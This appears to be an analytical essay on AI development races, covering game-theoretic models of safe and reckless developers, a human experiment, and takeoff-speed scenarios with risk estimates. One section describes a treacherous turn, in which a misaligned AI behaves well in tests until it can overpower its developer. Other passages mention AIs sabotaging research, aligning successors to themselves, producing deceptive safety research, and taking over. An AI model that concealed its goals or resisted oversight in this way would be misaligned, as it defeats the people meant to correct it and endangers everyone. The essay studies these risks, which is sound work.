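Inspections make almost no difference in a short race, because the lost income is tiny compared with the prize. The thresholds also stay the same if the disaster hits the safe rival too, since a safe developer that is losing to an unsafe one has very little left to lose. Adding competitors raises the selection threshold, because a larger group is more likely to include an unsafe team that outruns the rest. With N teams, the 3 in the second formula becomes N × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N). For five teams this is 11.4, which raises the threshold from 0.78 to 0.94.

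### When the prize is far off

Han and colleagues also consider a race of a million rounds for the same prize. The prize is then worth 0.01 per round, so the income from each round determines which strategy does better. At p_r = 0.6, unsafe play dominates in short races and the two safe strategies dominate in long ones.

With c = 1, b = 4, s = 1.5 and no inspections, two safe developers each earn 1 per round. An unsafe developer facing a safe one earns 2.4 but keeps only 40 percent of that on average, or 0.96, so it no longer gains by being unsafe.

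Most of the advantage over unsafe play belongs to the conditionally safe strategy. Without inspections, always-safe players have an advantage over always-unsafe players only if p_r is above 0.64, while conditionally safe players need only 0.25. Their threshold is lower partly because their payoff against an unsafe rival includes no risk of disaster, even though they play unsafe in every round after the first. If they faced the same risk as their rival, their threshold would be 0.5. Part of the apparent selection for prudence in the long race is therefore selection for unsafe play that the model treats as free of risk.

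Selection can also favour more caution than is good for the developers themselves. Without inspections, universal safety gives them a higher payoff than universal recklessness only when the risk is above 0.5. Between 0.25 and 0.5, selection favours conditionally safe players, although everyone would get a higher payoff by taking risks. Han and colleagues suggest encouraging risk-taking in that range, but this recommendation again depends on nobody outside the race being harmed.

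### Risk per race and risk per round

Safe play wins in long races because the prize is no longer worth rushing for, not because reckless developers have more time to have an accident. The risk p_r covers a whole race, however long the race is. At p_r = 0.6, an unsafe developer in a 100-round race plays about 67 rounds with a 1.4 percent chance of disaster in each. In a million-round race with the same p_r, it plays about 667,000 rounds with a chance of roughly one in 730,000 in each, so recklessness is about 10,000 times safer per round.

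Culling requires a risk that builds up over time. Han and colleagues do not calculate this, but their condition for short races can be adapted to it. Suppose an unsafe developer has a constant chance q of disaster in each round. It plays W/s rounds, so it gets through the race with probability (1 − q)^(W/s), which takes the place of 1 − p_r. Selection favours safety when this probability is below 1/(3s), which gives

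W > s·ln(3s)/(−ln(1 − q))

For s = 1.5 and q = 1 percent, the race has to last about 225 rounds. If a round is a month, that is almost 19 years at an annual risk of about 11 percent. At q = 5 percent, 44 rounds are enough. The required length increases with the speed of unsafe play, because a faster unsafe developer spends less time exposed to danger and collects the prize sooner. If unsafe play is three times as fast as safe play, instead of 1.5 times, the required length at q = 1 percent rises from 225 rounds to 656.

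This version assumes that the risk is the same in every round, that developers don't learn from near misses, and that a developer loses everything in a single disaster. It also assumes that the prize, spread over all the rounds, outweighs the income from each round. That holds at 225 rounds, where Han and colleagues' prize is worth 44 per round. But at q = 0.1 percent, the formula gives about 2,255 rounds, so the prize is worth only 4.4 per round and the short-race condition no longer holds.

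The risk in this model is a state hazard, which builds up with time. If each capability step carried the risk instead, the unsafe developer would face the risk of all W steps regardless of its speed, and selection would favour safety after about 150 steps with a 1 percent risk each.

### Imitation is not elimination

In Han and colleagues' model, a developer that has a disaster gets a payoff of zero but stays in the population and can race again. Unsafe play declines only when other players see that it earns low payoffs and stop copying it. If a reckless developer won a decisive strategic advantage, nobody else would be free to run another race, so later imitation could not correct the result.

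The players also compare average payoffs, which include the losses from disasters. Real developers may pay more attention to the firms that survive. Judged only by the unsafe developers that avoid disaster, unsafe play looks better than safe play whatever p_r is. If developers copied only visible winners, recklessness would spread at risk levels where this model selects against it.

Other features of the model understate the case for culling. When an unsafe developer has a disaster, the prize disappears instead of going to its safe rival. People who expect recklessness to correct itself expect the safe rival to take over. If the safe developer finished the race and collected the prize, the selection threshold would be (3s − 1)/(3s + 2), which is 0.54 for s = 1.5.

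In a single race where a disaster eliminates the developer that has it, a safe developer facing one unsafe rival wins whenever the rival has a disaster. The safe developer is therefore more likely to win if p_r is above 0.5. The table compares these versions for s = 1.5, and its last column uses a constant risk of 1 percent per round. Only the thresholds of 0.33, 0.78 and 0.94 come from Han and colleagues.

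| Condition | Minimum risk per race | Minimum length in rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Universal safety pays better than universal recklessness | 0.33 | 61 |
| A safe developer is the likelier winner of one race against one unsafe rival | 0.50 | 104 |
| Imitation favours safety if the safe rival inherits the prize | 0.54 | 116 |
| Imitation favours safety in the original two-team game | 0.78 | 225 |
| A safe developer is the likelier winner of one race against four unsafe rivals with independent risks | 0.84 | 275 |
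| Imitation favours safety in the original five-team game | 0.94 | 424 |

The minimum race length differs by a factor of about four between the two-team single race and the five-team imitation game, although the risk per round is the same. In every version, the reckless developer wins if the race is short enough.

The results also depend on who copies whom. Han and colleagues let every player meet every other, while Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, place the players on networks. A grid in which each player has four neighbours hardly changes the outcome. But in networks where a few players have many connections and most have few, unsafe play becomes less common at nearly all levels of risk, in both short and long races. Cimpeanu and colleagues suggest that regulators might change the behaviour of a whole population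 by influencing a minority of its members.

### Do competitors stay different?

Culling also requires prudent developers to still be in the race when the reckless ones fail, and in Han and colleagues' model they often aren't. New strategies appear so rarely that the population usually contains only one strategy and never more than two. When every player is unsafe, a disaster cannot shift the balance towards prudent players. Conditionally safe players don't help much, because they stop being safe as soon as they meet an unsafe rival.

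People may not behave like the players in the model. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) ran a similar game online for *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 people and analysed the choices of 338, who played in 172 pairs. Each participant represented a company racing a competitor. A safe move advanced the company by 1 step, while an unsafe one advanced it by 1.5 and earned more in that round. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2.

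A winner who had played unsafe risked losing everything, including the prize. The risk was proportional to the share of rounds the winner had played unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. Losers always kept what they had earned.

The main preregistered analysis compared the 60 and 90 percent groups. Participants in both played unsafe about 56 percent of the time, with a difference of 0.03 standard deviations between the groups. Participants' choices in a separate gambling task did not predict how often they played unsafe. The researchers added the 10 percent group after seeing that people were not behaving as their model predicted. That group played unsafe 64 percent of the time, about a third of a standard deviation more than each of the other groups.

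At a standard setting with strong selection, Fernández Domingos and Han's evolutionary model of the game predicts unsafe play 99 percent of the time at the lowest risk, 98 percent at the middle one and 2 percent at the highest. People responded to risk much less than this. The model fits the human data best when selection is so weak that players barely favour the better strategy. If developers respond to risk as the people in the experiment did, even a large risk of ruin might not make many of them careful.

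The rival's behaviour had a clearer effect. After a rival played unsafe, the odds that a participant would do so in the next round were about 1.8 to 2.4 times as high, depending on the regression. When the winner of a pair often played unsafe, the loser tended to as well, and this correlation was stronger at higher levels of risk. This is a problem for culling, because reckless players tended to have reckless rivals.

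The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just been safe, each step of lead cut a participant's odds of playing unsafe by about a quarter, but this result was barely significant (p = 0.048) and lost significance when the researchers left out the participant's first move. When the participant had just played unsafe, being ahead instead went with slightly more unsafe play. All the findings about rivals and race position came from exploratory analyses, and Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading them as causal. Participants also had only a few pounds at stake, which is very different from risking the loss of a company.

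The participants still differed in how they played. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, reanalysed the human data and compared them with the play of several AI models. They grouped the players' first five rounds into eleven common patterns and found all eleven among the humans. About 39 percent of people fell into a cautious group and 50 percent into a group that started aggressively or copied its rival, though the boundaries between these groups were blurry. Winners played unsafe 16 percentage points more often than losers.

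Each AI model had a much narrower range. GPT-5-nano fell into the cautious group in 99 percent of its races, while Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite never did. Companies that delegated such decisions to the same AI model might therefore lose much of the variety that human managers would bring. This is speculative, because it is unclear how well the AI models understood the game. Pham and colleagues thoroughly tested the understanding of only one model, a small one. It recalled the rules almost perfectly but updated the state of the race correctly only 22 percent of the time.

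### Why rivals may converge on recklessness

In Polborn's model of a shared disaster, competitors who calculate perfectly become equally reckless without copying each other, and the one that most wants to win determines how reckless they all are. The least careful competitor determines the danger for everyone, whereas in the earlier race model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, only the winner's safety precautions matter.

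Polborn's competitors also become more reckless when the technological advantage from looser safety restrictions does more to improve their chance of winning. In Polborn's numerical example, the competitor that most wants to win values victory a tenth as much as it fears catastrophe. In the safest equilibrium, two competitors accept a 6.7 percent chance of catastrophe if an advantage matters moderately, and 42 percent if it is ten times as decisive. There is also always an equilibrium in which everyone is as reckless as possible, because no competitor can reduce the danger by holding back alone.

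Polborn finds that two competitors are the worst case, at least if the keenest one would refuse a 50-50 gamble between winning and catastrophe. With five competitors instead of two, the figures in his example fall from 6.7 to 4.5 percent and from 42 to 32 percent. In a larger field, loosening restrictions a little further adds less to a competitor's chance of winning, but a catastrophe is just as bad.

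That result conflicts with Han and colleagues' five-team game and with a later model that Polborn co-authored. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. Splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts spending towards speed and makes catastrophe more likely if AGI arrives. The assumption that speed and safety draw on the same resources seems more realistic than Polborn's earlier one that loosening restrictions costs nothing, since safety research competes with other work for staff and computing power. A larger field might still contain more prudent developers, but this model gives little reason to expect them to stay prudent.

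When enough firms compete, they keep racing even if reaching AGI has a negative expected value for the firm that gets there. Dziuda explained in a Harris School of Public Policy article (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well race and hope to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) similarly finds that higher catastrophic risk widens the range of conditions in which rational developers deploy AI at an expected loss. This result conflicts with Fudenberg and Koh's finding that enough shared danger can stop both firms from racing at full speed.

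Polborn allows for one case in which competitors end up taking different amounts of risk. If recklessness costs money, because it means investing more in the dangerous technology, competitors that care much less about winning may choose to take less risk than the one that cares most. Culling would require these prudent competitors to outlive the reckless ones, but in his model they would die in the same catastrophe as everyone else.

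## A takeoff lasting days or weeks

Some writers on AI expect the kind of shared catastrophe that Polborn models to come within weeks of AI matching the people who build it. The idea goes back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, in which Good (1966) imagined a machine that far surpassed any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an intelligence explosion and thought the first such machine would be the last invention anyone needed to make, provided it stayed docile. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about AI risk since the early 2000s, and later Bostrom developed this into a scenario in which one project overtakes the rest of the world before anyone can react.

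### How one project could pull away

Bostrom's version rests on an equation, which Katja Grace sets out in *Superintelligence 6* (2014), another of her chapter summaries:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort going into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard it is to turn that effort into improvement. At first, people supply most of the effort. At what Bostrom calls the crossover, the AI begins to supply most of it, and from then on each improvement increases the effort available for the next.

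How fast the system improves after the crossover depends on recalcitrance. Suppose effort is proportional to the system's intelligence, and the first doubling takes a week. If recalcitrance stays constant, every doubling takes a week, so ten take ten weeks. If recalcitrance halves whenever intelligence doubles, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and ten take just under two weeks. If recalcitrance doubles whenever intelligence doubles, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, and ten take almost 20 years. Bostrom expected recalcitrance to hold steady or fall around human level, so he thought a fast or moderate takeoff was likely.

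A two-week takeoff would be shorter than any lead in Bostrom's list of Cold War technology races, where the shortest was about a month and the median was 20 months. The leader would finish its takeoff before a rival one month behind had begun. If gaps between projects follow an exponential distribution with a median of 20 months, the chance that the second project starts its takeoff within two weeks of the first is 1.6 percent. With a median of three months, the chance is still only 10 percent. Almost any front-runner would therefore win, however careless it had been.

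Before the crossover the leader has less of an advantage. Grace pointed out in the comments on her next post that if most of the improvement comes from the rest of the world, the rest of the world is presumably improving about as quickly. In the same discussion Christiano, who doubted the scenario, described how a small firm might still jump ahead. If AI research unexpectedly went from a small part of the economy to most of its value, a company could go from 0.01 percent of the world's resources to 90 percent.

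### Two weeks of ordinary risk

At a hazard rate of 5 percent a year, a reckless developer has about a 0.2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in two weeks. An even chance in that time would require a hazard rate of 18 a year, roughly 360 times as high. A developer with that rate would have about one chance in 70 million of lasting a year, so it would be very unlikely to have survived long enough to begin a takeoff.

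Selection among developers is just as weak. In the population from the first section, half the developers face a hazard of 1 percent a year and half face 20 percent. After two weeks, the prudent share of the survivors rises from 50 percent to 50.2 percent.

Accidents could still remove a reckless developer in the years before its takeoff. A hazard rate of 5 percent a year gives a 39 percent chance of failure over ten years. But those accidents would have to come from weaker AI systems and still be bad enough to end a company or a government project. Once the takeoff begins, nearly all the remaining danger is step hazard.

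### An AI that waits until it can win

A step hazard could strike early in the takeoff, while the developer's rivals are still safe, but fast-takeoff writers have a reason to expect it late. Training might produce a misaligned AI, meaning one with goals its developer did not intend. If the AI understands its situation, it can work out that bad behaviour now would get it retrained or switched off, so it does better by cooperating until nobody can stop it. Bostrom calls the moment when it stops cooperating the "treacherous turn".

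In that case the catastrophe and the decisive strategic advantage arrive together, because the AI turns on its developer once it is strong enough to defeat everyone. The reckless developer fails, but its prudent rivals lose too, because the AI holds the advantage. Recent work on international relations has begun to treat this as a distinct outcome. A state with superintelligence might impose a hierarchy on other states, but a superintelligence that escaped human control "might itself become the hierarch" (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*).

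This leaves little chance that an accident will eliminate a reckless developer before it wins or its AI takes over. Suppose the developer has a 60 percent chance of producing a misaligned system, and one in ten such systems reveals its misalignment early, in an accident that ruins only the developer. Then the race is left to prudent rivals 6 percent of the time, the AI takes over 54 percent of the time, and the developer wins the remaining 40 percent.

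Concealment also means that a long record without accidents doesn't show that a developer is careful. A careless developer's AI and a careful developer's AI would both behave well in tests, for years if necessary.

The one-in-ten figure is open to objection, because a misaligned AI might overestimate its strength and act too soon, or its developer might catch it by reading its internal workings. Experts also disagree about how likely training is to produce a scheming system. But speed makes an early mistake less likely to help. If an AI takes three days to go from being able to ruin its developer to being able to defeat the world, a mistake can help only if it happens in those three days. Adler, in a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), contrasts AI with spaceflight, where a failed landing sets engineers back a few years and hundreds of millions of dollars, but they can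 try again. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the book, think that failing to control a superintelligence could kill everyone on Earth.

### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of such a race. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, builds the first powerful AI. Its project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster.

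A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 1, a team thinks another team's success is as bad as a disaster, and at e = 0 it doesn't mind who wins.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one team lowers its safety level by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The price is an extra probability ε of disaster in the 1/n of races that it would have won anyway. The gain and the price balance at

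s = μ/(en)

or at complete safety if that formula gives more than 1. A low μ means that skill matters little and cutting corners matters a lot, so teams cut more corners.

Teams that know their own capability, but nobody else's, choose s = x/(en − e + 1), where x is that capability and s is again capped at 1. If all capabilities are public, the most capable team wins, and its safety depends on Δ, its lead over the runner-up. The leader can raise s to Δ/e before the runner-up would gain by cutting its own precautions to overtake. At e = 1, a leader ahead by 0.1 runs a 90 percent risk of disaster, and one ahead by 0.5 runs a 50 percent risk. Leopold Aschenbrenner likewise writes in *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024) that every month of lead will matter for safety.

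The table gives the risk of disaster from these formulas at μ = 1, where the largest possible gap in capability is worth as much as abandoning all precautions.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

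More enmity always makes the race more dangerous, and adding teams usually does too. The exception is when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. Then only weak teams cut corners, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams. At μ = 5 and e = 0.5, the risk is 3 percent with two teams and 1.3 percent with five.

Information raises the risk in Armstrong and colleagues' model, which surprised them. Ignorance is always safest, because a team that doesn't know it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has no particular reason to gamble. They thought researchers in 2013 were close to this state of ignorance, knowing their own resources but not how hard AI would be to build.

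Enmity may be easier to change than knowledge. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a promise by every firm to give away part of any enormous profit from AI. If the winner gives away half, and all the firms value those donations as much as their own profits, an enmity of 1 has the same effect as an enmity of 0.5. For two firms that know everything, that lowers the risk from 67 to 42 percent.

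The model does not include the passage of time. Teams choose their precautions, the team with the highest score wins, and the winner's AI then turns out to be safe or unsafe. So a team that cuts corners cannot have an accident and drop out before the race ends. If the winner's AI causes an accident, every team gets zero. Bova and colleagues note that this assumption fits a disaster that hits all firms equally, such as one that leads to a complete ban on the technology.

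The most careful team can win the race. When teams know only their own capability, more capable teams take more precautions, and the most capable team wins. With two teams at μ = 1 and e = 1, the winner is more careful than its rival but still causes a disaster two times in three.

The model's result depends heavily on the disaster being shared. If a disaster removed only the winner, and the runner-up could then finish with its own precautions, coming second would be worth something and neither team would gamble as much to come first. For two teams that know nothing about capabilities, with μ = 1 and e = 1, the equilibrium condition becomes s² = 1 − s/2, and the safety level rises from 0.5 to 0.78. The first project would fail 22 percent of the time instead of 50, and both would fail only about 5 percent of the time. However, a second attempt is probably least likely in a takeoff of two weeks.

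### Is a decisive lead also the most dangerous kind?

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, reach a similar conclusion from the demands of military dominance. They address people who want the United States to race for artificial superintelligence because the first country to have it would gain a decisive military advantage. Their argument has three steps:

- An advantage is relative, so the new AI would have to beat existing militaries, every other advanced AI system and any plausible coalition of the two.
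- If AI improved gradually, other states would build their own or step in to stop the leader, so a decisive advantage probably requires an extremely rapid jump in capability.
- In such a jump, methods for controlling AI may fail as systems grow by orders of magnitude, and developers have very little time to invent new ones.

A developer is therefore most likely to lose control of its AI when the AI advances fast enough to be decisive. Racing makes this worse by moving people and money from control research to capabilities. Losing control would also do the most damage in this case, because the AI is assumed to be able to overpower the world's armed forces. A shorter version in AI Frontiers, *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025), goes further and calls reliable control at such a pace nearly impossible.

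The second step seems sound as a claim about what is likely. Katzke and Futerman accept that a front-runner could pull away slowly, but they think this is unlikely because rivals would see it coming and because gradual gains tend to spread across borders.

The third step is weaker. Control depends on how much safety research gets done before each jump in capability, and calendar time is only a rough guide to that. If AI systems could do the safety research too, they might do years of it in two weeks. But people would have to trust the results. An untrustworthy AI could produce safety research that looked good, and human experts could not check years of work in two weeks. So I think the step still holds as a claim about what is likely, but not as a claim that the alternative is nearly impossible.

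Katzke and Futerman say they take no position on how likely loss of control is, and claim only that it is more likely if AI can give a decisive advantage. But in their summary they call the probability high, which doesn't follow. Suppose a very fast takeoff makes loss of control five times as likely. If alignment is easy and the slow-takeoff risk is 1 percent, the racing state still has a 95 percent chance of keeping control. If the slow-takeoff risk is 15 percent, its chance is only 25 percent.

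Their own example shows why the level matters. In it, the United States believes it has a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it holds back, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build one, with results it considers equally bad. A state that cares only about its own survival would build superintelligence unless its estimate of losing control rose above 20 percent. If alignment proves easy, the remaining arguments against racing are the danger of war and the danger of giving a few people too much power at home. Easy alignment would also mean that the reckless developer wins rather than being culled.

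### Could a takeoff be this fast?

The economist Robin Hanson has argued against Yudkowsky's scenario since 2008, and the two later published their debate as a book. In 2014, Hanson reviewed Bostrom on his blog, Overcoming Bias, and asked how one project with a tiny fraction of the world's resources could innovate faster than everyone else combined. He thinks intelligence is a name for having thousands of good mental tools, and that there is no single place to improve them all. He compared the idea to someone in the year 1000 picturing a blacksmith who forges "industry" in his shop and brandishes it in the town square. Even if better software speeds up further software development, his objection stands if rivals get nearly as much of the speedup.

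Grace had a related doubt about the crossover. If Google made web searches 10 percent faster, and its staff spent 0.5 percent of their time searching, it would make its next improvements only 1.0005 times as fast. She also questioned Bostrom's suggestion that a new human-level AI could leap ahead by reading the internet or buying more hardware, because its developers would already have used such easy gains to reach human level. Developers have since trained language models on much of the internet, so she was right about the reading. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* argues more generally that Bostrom's considerations matter only if one already assumes a fast takeoff.

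Parts of the sceptical case now look weaker. Hanson thought software might take centuries to rival human abilities, but Rendall and colleagues report that many people now expect this within a decade. They say the use of AI coding agents in AI engineering is arguably an early stage of the feedback loop. But they also cite work on bottlenecks by James Fearon (2025) and Paul Scharre (2026), who point out that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production.

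Bottlenecks are a particular problem for a two-week takeoff. Suppose ten years of research at the old human pace has to fit into those two weeks, a speed-up of about 260 times. If even 0.4 percent of the work cannot go faster, because an experiment has to run or a machine has to arrive, that part alone takes two weeks. If 10 percent cannot go faster, the takeoff lasts at least a year. Nobody can build a chip factory in two weeks, so the improvement would have to come almost entirely from better software on existing chips, and testing new software takes computing time. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse (2025), who are far from sceptical, consider a century of technological progress in a decade likely if AI companies keep scaling up. That would be a tenfold speed-up, though they don't rule out a much larger one.

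Believers in a fast takeoff can reply that an AI might find ways around the slow steps, for example by learning more from each experiment. It also might not need its own factories. One commenter on Grace's post cited Cortés and Pizarro, who brought down empires with a few hundred men. Daniel Kokotajlo added that an AI could likewise work through human allies. Others objected that the Spanish owed much of their success to local rebels who joined them and to diseases they spread by accident.

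A stronger reply is that bottlenecks might delay a fast takeoff without preventing it. Issawiki's *Soft-hard takeoff* describes AI improving gradually until it crosses some threshold of general ability, then improving explosively. Years of steady progress would be poor evidence against this. The page also quotes the engineer Eric Drexler, who thinks any fast takeoff would probably begin in a world that slower progress had already transformed. He expects that before the takeoff, AI could already be strategically decisive in the hands of a resourceful group of people. If he is right, a reckless developer might win the race with weaker AI, months or years before any fast takeoff.

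## A takeoff lasting about eighteen months

An 18-month takeoff leaves almost forty times as long for accidents as a two-week one. In the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), a full-speed takeoff takes 18 months and has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. That is an average hazard rate of 0.92 a year, twice the 0.46 at which an accident would have an even chance of stopping an 18-month sprint. The AI Futures Project is an American nonprofit that writes detailed scenarios about AI. Its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI.

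### From *AI 2027* to *AI 2040*

The project's best-known scenario is *AI 2027* (2025). In it, AI systems overtake people at writing software, then at AI research, and then become superintelligent, all within months of each other in 2027. In one ending, a race between the United States and China leads to loss of control, and in the other the race slows down. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a guide for business readers, reports that when the writing began, Kokotajlo gave roughly even odds of events moving at least this fast. By the time the scenario was finished, his median date for AGI was 2028, and his co-authors' medians ranged from 2031 to 2035.

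The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* followed in July 2026. In this scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments agree to delay it until 2040. The project says it is recommending the delay, not predicting it.

The 18 months and the 75 percent come from the shorter proposal of August 2026, which suggests ways for the American government to slow its own AI companies down. It measures the takeoff between two milestones:

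- Automated Coder, an AI so good at programming that a company would rather fire all its human software engineers than stop using it.
- Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which outperforms the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The team's median dates for the Automated Coder range from 2027 to 2030. If development continues at full speed, the rest of the takeoff takes a year and a half, with a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover. The team thinks a safety-case regime could cut that risk to around 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China. Under such a regime, outside assessors with access to each company's internal systems would estimate the company's risk, and the government would cap that risk.

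The AI Futures Project offers these figures "for the sake of example" and says it is highly uncertain about the speed of takeoff and the difficulty of alignment. The example also caps the chance of catastrophe at roughly 1 percent a month for each of three companies. At that cap, the three together would reach a 40 percent chance of catastrophe in about 17 months, so the example seems to assume that the regime hardly slows the takeoff. If the regime stretched the takeoff to 30 months, the same cap would allow a 59 percent chance. Racing at full speed works out to about 2.6 percent a month per company.

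### Why the project expects a takeover

The AI Futures Project gives reasons for expecting a high risk, but no calculation that leads to 75 percent. Change would be so rapid that a training run might produce a much more capable model than the company had planned for. AI systems doing AI research might sabotage it or align the next model to themselves. In the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo says that alignment is probably solvable with enough time, but that the current trajectory does not leave enough. According to Hamamoto's summary, *AI 2040* also argues that a few extra months would not make up for understaffed, hurried safety teams that overrate their own results. These are good reasons to worry, but they support 50 or 90 percent about as well as 75 percent.

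In a supplement to the scenario *AI 2040*, co-author Eli Lifland estimated the risk under several policies. The table shows his medians, as Hamamoto reports them, for policies that begin in early 2029. The last column converts them to hazard rates, assuming all the danger falls within the takeoff.

| Policy | Length of takeoff | Chance of AI takeover | Hazard rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race at nearly full speed | about 1 year | 75% | 1.39 |
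| Leading lab spends part of its lead on safety | about 1.1 years | 60% | 0.83 |
| Domestic regulation | about 1.5 years | 55% | 0.53 |
| Sabotage of China's program, cyber only | about 2 years | 50% | 0.35 |
| Sabotage of China's program, including physical attacks | about 3 years | 50% | 0.23 |
| Verified international slowdown | about 6 years | 28% | 0.05 |

Lifland says he is "very much not confident" in the precise figures. His takeoffs end with an AI capable of taking over, which may be why his race is shorter than 18 months. The project's safety-case regime is a form of domestic regulation, but his 55 percent for domestic regulation is well above the project's 40 percent for that regime, perhaps because he gives a median across good and bad versions of the policy. Five of the scenario's authors put the chance that the race happens at 25 to 50 percent.

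In Lifland's estimates, the slowdown makes the takeoff six times as long as in the race but cuts the cumulative hazard to about a quarter, presumably because people would use the extra time to make AI safer. If the danger were mainly a state hazard, the longer takeoff would be more dangerous instead.

### Gan's three competing labs

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's example to model how time, safety research and competition might interact. In the model, three labs each develop their own AI. A capability index, F, runs from 0 at the Automated Coder to 1 at Top-Expert-Dominating AI. Each lab's computing power doubles every six months, and a racing lab spends 50 percent of it on capability research, 5 percent on safety research and the rest on serving customers.

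Quadrupling the computing power for capability research doubles the speed of progress. Better AI also speeds up research, by a factor of ten over the takeoff. Together, the two effects make capability rise about 28 times as fast at the end as at the beginning. A racing lab takes about 15 months to get halfway up the index and three more to finish.

The hazard rate at any moment is

[h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S)

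The first term in the brackets is the state hazard, the second is the step hazard, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. At the standard rate of safety research, a year's work multiplies the hazard by 0.36. By the end of an 18-month takeoff, the hazard is about a fifth of what it would be with no safety knowledge. State and step hazard each contribute half the danger in a full-speed takeoff.

Nobody has measured how productive safety research is, so Gan had to choose a value. He picked the rate at which a 12-month pause at the start, with safety research continuing, would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent. The AI Futures Project gave the 40 percent figure for a safety-case regime, not a pause, and Gan acknowledges that applying it to a pause is an assumption. If safety research were a quarter less productive than he assumed, the labs in his model would race as fast as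 they could and the chance of catastrophe would rise to 89 percent.

The labs compete for commercial leadership. Finishing a year ahead of two equal rivals raises a lab's chance of winning it from 33 to 55 percent. No lab in the model can gain a decisive strategic advantage, so the closest thing to victory is finishing the takeoff. Gan also assumes that the danger ends at that point, for instance because a very capable AI that is still under control could help align its successors.

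The labs' pace depends on how much a delay must reduce the risk of catastrophe for them to accept it. Under a common rule that sets the same pace for everyone, another month of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the cumulative hazard by at least 0.0025, enough to offset receiving the profits a month later. A racing lab requires a reduction of 0.083, or 33 times as much. Part of the difference is that a catastrophe would destroy all three labs' profits, but each lab considers only its own. Most of it is that a month's delay also improves the rivals' chances of winning the prize.

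| Situation | Computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs under a common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Three labs with the prize awarded by lottery | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
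| Three labs under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The row for three racing labs is an input. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from the AI Futures Project and adjusted the importance of the prize until the labs chose to spend half their computing power on capability research. The other rows are results, which he describes as calculations about a scenario, not estimates of real risk. A lab that spends 0.06 percent on capability research can still finish because its total computing power grows almost 2,900-fold in 69 months.

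The row with a 12-month limit probably understates what a year of delay could achieve, because it holds safety research at 5 percent of computing power. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan considers a lab that first puts everything into safety research, then catches up on capabilities with the larger computers it has by then. The lab finishes at most 12 months late, and the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent instead of 47, even if safety research is somewhat less productive than in the standard scenario. A prudent lab might therefore not have to fall very far behind, but it couldn't serve customers at first.

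Racing labs offset part of the benefit of better safety research by speeding up. If safety research were 25 percent more productive, the chance of catastrophe would be 63 percent at the labs' old pace. But the labs would increase capability research from 50 to 61 percent of computing power, raising the chance to 66 percent. Gan finds that if every lab published its capability findings immediately, they would slow to the pace of the common rule, because none could get ahead.

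### The danger comes late

Gan assumes that three quarters of the cumulative hazard falls in the upper half of the capability index, which a racing lab covers in the last three months. The AI Futures Project says only that the early stages of takeoff might carry less risk than the later ones.

The timing strongly affects whether an accident stops the labs before they reach a given capability. The next table shows this effect, calculated from Gan's formulas. The last column assumes a total risk of 25 percent, which Gan uses as a cautious, lower-risk case.

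| Progress up the capability index | Month | Chance of getting this far (75% total risk) | Chance of getting this far (25% total risk) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 11 | 88% | 97% |
| Half | 15 | 71% | 93% |
| Three quarters | 17 | 48% | 86% |
| Nine tenths | 17.7 | 34% | 80% |
| All | 18 | 25% | 75% |

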